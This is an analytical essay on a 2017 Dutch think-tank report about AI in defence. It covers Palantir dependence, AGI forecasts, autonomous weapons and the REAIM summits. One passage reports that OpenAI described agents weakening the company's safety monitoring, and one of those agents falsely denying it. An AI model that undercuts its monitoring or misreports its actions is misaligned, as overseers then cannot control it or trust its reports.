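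The Netherlands is doing roughly what they advised on unmanned combat aircraft. In a June 2026 committee debate, a member said that the ministry had joined an American development programme and urged it to look more widely (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The Ministerie van Defensie has told parliament that two larger international fighter programmes are at too early a stage to offer such a capability, though it is still exploring others.

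There seems to be no reliable total for what Europe spends on military AI. The often-cited 800 billion euros is the figure for ReArm Europe, the European Union's 2025 plan for all defence spending. SWP reports that about 650 billion of this would come from letting governments exceed the EU's budget rules, and that only 15 countries had used this option when it wrote. Computable reported in April 2025 that the Dutch defence ministry would invest 117 million euros a year in advanced technology for electronic warfare and for communication and information systems. That figure includes AI but does not list it separately.

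It would be wrong to credit the 2017 report with any of this. The July 2026 letter does not cite the report, and it uses the word "ecosystem" mainly for companies, research institutes and armed forces, not for fishermen or mothers with smartphones. The ministry was also using the word before the report appeared, as De Spiegeleire and colleagues acknowledge. Their work did reach politicians. HCSS's *Testimony from Tim Sweijs on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Sweijs referred to it at a European Parliament hearing, which HCSS's *Tim Sweijs at the European Parliament SEDE Public Hearing* dates to 10 October 2018. That is not evidence that the work changed policy. De Spiegeleire does not appear to have returned to the advice in public, apart from his general call in 2025 for European states to transform their defence institutions.

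### Is it still safe to buy American?

The advice to buy from a leading ally assumes that the ally will keep selling on acceptable terms. The Netherlands has a good test case in Palantir, an American company whose software combines data from many sources to help commanders make decisions. In a letter to parliament of 29 June 2026, the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) wrote that Palantir dominates this market and that its technology gives the Dutch forces a substantial operational advantage. An American frontrunner developed the product and a smaller state bought it, which is roughly what the 2017 report recommended.

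The ministry now wants to replace Palantir and is working towards a European system. This should have a functioning base by mid-2028, after which the ministry can gradually phase Palantir out. Its officials are discussing a joint development plan with Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Norway. In the meantime, Palantir stays under three safeguards. Only vetted employees with Dutch nationality may enter the network, the data remain in a private cloud in the Netherlands, and Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata such as usage statistics.

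These safeguards limit what Palantir can learn about Dutch operations, but they would not help much if the company stopped supporting the software, whether by choice or on Washington's orders. A missile in a Dutch depot would still work for some time after a dispute with the United States, but decision software needs constant maintenance, and armies build their routines around it. So the report's advice to buy later suits simple hardware better than software, even though the report is about AI.

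The replacement is uncertain too. Monterie (2026), in *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir*, reports that the State Secretary for Defence expects a European alternative before the end of 2028, a looser deadline than the mid-2028 target. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026) says the new system "could eventually" replace key Palantir functions. In October, members of parliament Kathmann and Bolhuis (2026) were still asking, in *De afhankelijkheid van Palantir bij Defensie*, whether the government had a concrete plan for the phase-out.

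The cost is also unclear. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, an internal note of 23 June, states that the white paper includes the investment. Six days later, the ministry told parliament that it was still working out how much it needed.

Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) report in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that other European defence ministries are also trying to reduce their dependence on Palantir and on American technology in general. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that some officials doubt a substitute is ready and say Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience.

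The political reasons go beyond one company. Kremidas-Courtney writes in *How to Spend it* that the American suspension of military aid to Ukraine was one of the events that forced European governments to reconsider their security. The Centre for European Reform's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* describes the United States as reducing its conventional contribution to NATO while its allies do more. In an April policy letter, the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) still called the United States an important ally, but wrote that Europe had relied on others for too long.

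The recommendation to get close to Google and Microsoft has the same weakness, since it would make the lower rows of the grid depend on American firms. In May 2026, the main groups in the European Parliament warned against relying on foreign AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, 2026).

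Small states can't simply stop buying American. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that Europe can gain both autonomy and readiness for war, but not on the same timeline. A ministry that dropped Palantir's software tomorrow would be more independent but less able to fight. The Netherlands' plan to keep the software while building a replacement seems reasonable, provided the temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent.

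### The case for home-grown capability

The case for Europe to act now is partly about timing. *ReArm Europe* (Stijnman, 2025) starts from a warning by the head of Dutch military intelligence that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO before 2030. Much of the equipment Europe is ordering will arrive after that date. Stijnman, a Dutch lieutenant colonel at the Clingendael Institute, therefore wants Europe to use AI in the short term to connect the weapons it already has.

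De Spiegeleire relies on the idea of "architectural innovation", in which the parts of a product stay much the same but work together in a new way. AI could link separate air defences, artillery, drones and ammunition supply without replacing any of them. His example is Ukraine, which trains small AI models on small datasets and connects its units through the Delta system. He writes that before 2022 Ukrainian forces needed 12 to 48 hours to identify and engage a new target, and that they now need 3 to 15 minutes.

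Stijnman calls this a disruptive effect. He distinguishes it from AI as a disruptive technology, which creates new services such as automatically written battle plans and which he would leave until after 2030. The web summary in the Clingendael Institute's *ReArm Europe* (2025) confuses the two and recommends AI "as a disruptive technology" for the short term.

The gain in speed is impressive, but he does not show how much of it comes from AI. Drones that watch the front continuously and a shared digital map would save many hours even without AI. His timetable for generative AI also looks too slow now that the Pentagon has given language models to its whole staff. But the main proposal is sound, because it starts with equipment that Europe has already paid for. It also improves on the advice to monitor and wait, since no frontrunner will connect Dutch artillery to German air defence unless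 someone asks and pays for it. Stijnman wants the European Defence Agency to help coordinate this work, as arms companies cannot do it alone.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues could rightly reply that small states still cannot match great-power budgets. A decade ago, the Pentagon's planned request for new technology in a single year was dozens of times larger than the whole five-year Dutch programme for long-range weapons. It would also be wasteful for every European country to build its own version of everything. *The EU as a Security and Military Actor in Uncertain Times* cites an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that fragmented defence markets already cost 24 to 75 billion euros a year.

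But a small state can build something useful without matching the Pentagon. The EU's security institute, EUISS (2026), argues that Europe can defend itself without replicating everything America does. The Dutch drone plan takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. The ministry wants Dutch firms to make critical components in fields where they can lead internationally, so that other countries come to depend on them as well. This is close to the old advice to "explore new niches", but applied to weapons. For large systems such as decision software, the Netherlands will need partners to share the cost and will have to accept a product that Germany and France have also helped design.

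## Superintelligence, autonomous weapons and strategic stability

In 2017, when most defence reports ignored superintelligence, De Spiegeleire and colleagues gave it a column in their option table and said it calls for a fundamental rethink of defence. They thought human-level AI might arrive while warships and aircraft then entering service were still in use, and that superintelligence would probably follow fairly soon. They also thought human evolution shows how badly other species can fare once a more intelligent one appears.

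### The expert survey

The dates come from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They put the question to participants in a mostly theoretical AI conference, participants in conferences on general AI, Greek AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The combined answers were:

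| Chance of human-level AI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years |

De Spiegeleire and his co-authors use the median dates, 2022 and 2040, and point out that both fall within the period that defence planners already consider and within the working life of expensive equipment. The mean for the 50 per cent date is 2081, which is beyond the service life of a frigate delivered in 2017.

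The median is a reasonable choice here. Because answers can't be in the past but can be centuries away, a few very late ones pull the mean upwards. If nine experts say 2040 and a tenth says 2440, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2080. The standard deviation of 153 years suggests that something like this happened. But the median alone doesn't show a planner how widely the experts disagreed. The 100 most cited authors were more cautious than the whole sample, with a median of 2050.

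The case for planning holds whether one uses the mean or the median. Even on the mean estimate, the chance reaches 10 per cent by 2036, and ministries prepare for many less likely dangers. The authors need the medians for their stronger claim, that most experts expect general AI by the middle of the century. The medians support that claim imperfectly, because the survey asked about an easier target than general AI as the authors define it.

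### Tipping point or another winter?

A page before the survey, the authors cite a review of 95 predictions about AI by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. The review found that experts' forecasts contradict each other considerably and are indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which makes it an awkward introduction to a table of expert forecasts. The authors later write that they have shown expert and lay assessments "to differ", which contradicts the review.

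Their better argument relies on conditions in 2017. AI had twice gone through a "winter", when disappointing results led governments and companies to cut funding. The authors compare the possibility of a third winter with a "tipping point" towards an intelligence explosion, and give four reasons for expecting the tipping point:

- **Funding:** Companies such as Google, Baidu and Microsoft had put AI at the centre of their plans, and carmakers and drug companies were investing too.
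- **Open research:** Companies published powerful algorithms that start-ups around the world could use and improve.
- **Data:** Algorithms had a rapidly growing supply of detailed data to learn from.
- **Visible success:** People could see AI working in everyday products, which the authors consider the most important difference from earlier booms.

Their own history of the field weakens two of these reasons. Sales of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to 2 billion in 1988, and Japan, the United States and Britain all funded large programmes. The AI winter still came, so money and commercial success are not enough to prevent one. The authors could answer that the money in 2017 came from far more industries, and they were right that no winter was about to start. Their point about openness has held up least well, since the leading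 American companies now keep their strongest models and many of their methods to themselves.

All four reasons also don't fully support the authors' conclusion. They explain why investment would continue, but not why machines would speed up their own improvement, which an intelligence explosion requires. The authors try to fill this gap by imagining that Google's search, email, maps and driverless cars would share what they had learned and so grow into a general AI. General-purpose AI instead came mainly from training single large models on enormous amounts of text.

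Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence have moved much closer since then. In November 2026 Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence was the report's starting point, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Armstrong and Sotala's warning about experts also applies to Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind.

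Tests of what models can do are better evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person as much as 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, mostly software tasks. But that same month the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. Human-level AI in the survey's sense had therefore probably not arrived, but 2040 now looks late rather than early.

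### Does evolution tell us about machines?

De Spiegeleire and colleagues extend their account of human evolution to superintelligence, arguing that it would be to humans roughly what humans were to the animals they drove to extinction. They conclude that its arrival could bring "major – maybe even existential – threats" and needs extraordinary care.

People design machines and decide what they learn from, which systems they can reach and whether to run them at all. Mammoths had no such control over humans. Humans also hunted and took land because evolution had given them a need for food and space. A machine may have no such needs, and intelligence alone doesn't create them. The authors' own definition of intelligence does not specify which goals a machine will have.

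But designing a machine gives people less control over it than this reply implies. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably predict the result. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These agents acted against their designers' wishes even though they were far from superintelligent.

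The analogy has another problem, because the authors credit human success mainly to cooperation. On that account, a machine cleverer than any individual would still have to contend with states, companies and armies. It would be more dangerous if thousands of copies could cooperate better than people do, which is possible, but what happened to the mammoths is not evidence for it. The fate of other species is a good reason to take the question seriously, though it is poor evidence of how likely a disaster is.

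The appendix to the 2017 report is a more useful starting point. It reprints the 23 Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had recently agreed at a conference on beneficial AI. Under those on goals and control, highly autonomous systems should pursue aims compatible with human values, systems able to improve themselves should be subject to strict safety measures, and competing teams should cooperate instead of cutting corners on safety. Another principle is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

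The principles have no inspectors or penalties to enforce them. One principle is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which De Spiegeleire and colleagues urge defence organisations to secure advantageous positions in the AI world. A ministry could try to do both, but they do not explain which should come first when the two conflict.

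### Would AI make war more humane?

De Spiegeleire and colleagues thought AI might make war more humane, because better information allows earlier action, more non-lethal force and fewer mistakes about targets. The war in Ukraine gives reason for doubt. United Nations human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties there in January 2025 than any other weapon. People steered most of these drones by camera, so this is evidence about precision more than about AI, though the two are related. Accurate weapons spare civilians only if their users want to spare them, and users can attack far more often when the weapons are cheap.

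The authors also suggested that China might give up "meaningful human control" sooner than the United States in order to make faster decisions. They based this on the Chinese military's habit of letting technology determine tactics. But their survey of armed forces also describes Israel's Harpy, a drone that could reportedly find and attack enemy radars without human supervision, and a Russian defence establishment that was uneasy about full autonomy.

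Recent diplomacy doesn't support a simple contrast between a cautious America and a reckless China. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, voted against it, as did Russia. China says AI should stay under human control. These positions don't show what either army would do in a war, and a government can promise human control while building weapons that work without it.

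The prediction of a "Sputnik moment" has held up better. The Soviet satellite of 1957 frightened the United States into a space race, and De Spiegeleire and his co-authors thought a vivid demonstration of human-level AI could have a similar effect. Something similar had already happened on a small scale. After Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, South Korea announced that it would invest about 840 million dollars in AI by 2020. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen used the same phrase for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That model was cheap and capable but not human-level, and the race was already well under way, so there may never be a single moment that starts it.

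The report describes how artificial intelligence could either strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack, and submarines make this possible because they are hard to find. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency tested Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship designed to search for quiet submarines and follow them for months. If a fleet of such ships worked well, a state might fear losing its submarines at the start of a war, and so have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

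However, the authors also cite experts who think more capable drones could make the border between North and South Korea safer, because attacks would be harder to hide. Both effects come from better surveillance, which is likely to improve stability when it exposes an attacker's preparations and weaken it when it exposes the other side's means of retaliation.

### Killer drones or prevention?

The authors expected governments and citizens to discuss AI for prevention and resilience more constructively than "killer drones". Talks on weapons have been hard, as they expected. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The experts there had a mandate until 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument, but states would still have to negotiate the instrument itself.

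Prevention may not be an easier subject. Software for identifying people who may turn violent raises fears about surveillance and false accusations. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover military and national security uses, but it shows that prevention can be controversial even when no weapon is involved. The authors partly acknowledge this, writing that earlier disputes over surveillance and drones may already have "poisoned the well".

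### Can small states bring governments together?

De Spiegeleire and colleagues ask whether governments could unite "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to keep AI under control while also building up their own AI capabilities. In their summary, they suggest that small and medium-sized powers may be well placed to take the initiative, but in their conclusion they leave open whether a large or a small country would do so.

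The Netherlands has since tried something similar for military AI. In 2023 it hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and South Korea and Spain hosted later ones in 2024 and February 2026. The summits cover today's military systems, not superintelligence, so they can show only whether smaller states can lead. There is no sign that the 2017 report inspired them.

The smaller states easily attracted governments to the meetings, but signatures have become harder to get. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document and more than 60 the second's, but only 40 had endorsed the Spanish one about three weeks after the summit. Counts of the Spanish document's signatories differ because governments kept joining. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint gives 35 signatories out of 85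 countries attending, while the undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* has 45. That list includes the Netherlands but not the United States or China. The United States had endorsed the document from Seoul.

The text committed its signatories to little, since its 20 principles are non-binding. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so each could decide what to reveal. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays a Beijing Daily reporter's view that Washington did not want to sign binding rules, but that cannot be the whole explanation because these rules were not binding. China also declined to sign,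 although its own statement at the summit promised openness and deeper cooperation with all countries.

One speaker told Reuters that rapid progress makes it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use, and that the two "go hand-in-hand". This is very close to the 2017 proposal. The difficulty, as the summit shows, is that a state that fears falling behind can agree with both aims but act only on developing military AI.

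HCSS also takes part in this process by hosting the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts that turns general principles into practical advice. Five commissioners presented its report in Spain. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* says that the outcome document refers to that report, and that this demonstrates the commission's "direct contribution to advancing policy action". HCSS is judging a commission that it hosts, and the reference shows that the drafters knew the report and thought it worth mentioning, but not that any army has changed its practice.

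The next step would be to apply the principles. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the outcome document makes this a priority. RSIS argues that any further summit must move beyond such documents, but says it is unclear whether there will be one. Smaller states could still do useful work without the great powers, for example by agreeing among themselves how to test military AI before they buy it. They would have some influence as customers, though not over the weapons that the United States and China build for themselves.

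Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

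Two rivals are discussing limits while they arm, much as De Spiegeleire and colleagues imagined, but neither is a small power. The 2017 report's seventh recommendation, which suggested that superintelligence might open new ways to engage with China, matches events better. Axios described the September agreement as one on a "super intelligence" dialogue. Even without a treaty, an incident channel could help by letting one side explain a malfunction before the other mistakes it for an attack. Small states can offer drafts, experts and neutral places to meet, but they cannot make the two governments put their agreement in writing.

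### Matthijs Maas on arms control

Outside HCSS, the clearest use of the 2017 report is Polischuk's plan for Ukraine, which borrowed the report's four layers of defence and used them to shape its proposal. But Polischuk was writing about how defence is organised and did not take up the argument about superintelligence. In AI governance, the report's concerns are easiest to follow in the later work of Matthijs Maas, one of its three authors.

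In 2019 Maas published an article in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* on whether arms control could work for military AI. He compared AI with nuclear weapons. This is a better comparison than the one with extinct mammals, because it concerns rival states that tried to limit machines they had built themselves. He argued that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. His argument gives some support to the 2017 call for dialogue. It also suggests a purpose for bodies such as the REAIM commission, though experts still need governments that are willing to listen to them.

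Maas was more sceptical about human control. He drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are unavoidable in systems whose parts are complex and closely connected, because a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. Many military AI systems fit this description, so he considered assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. The 2017 report had treated such control mainly as something a government might choose to give up, whereas Maas later argued that a government might formally retain control but lose it in practice.

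In a 2023 book chapter, De Spiegeleire, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, partly because existing weapons of mass destruction were cheaper for that purpose. They were more worried about AI in or around nuclear weapons, where it could make escalation more likely. This worry develops the concern about submarines that the 2017 report had mentioned only briefly, and it does not depend on superintelligence. It is also relevant to the promise that Bessent described, because an officer who has two minutes to check a machine's warning of a missile attack is involved in the decision but may have no real means of questioning the warning.
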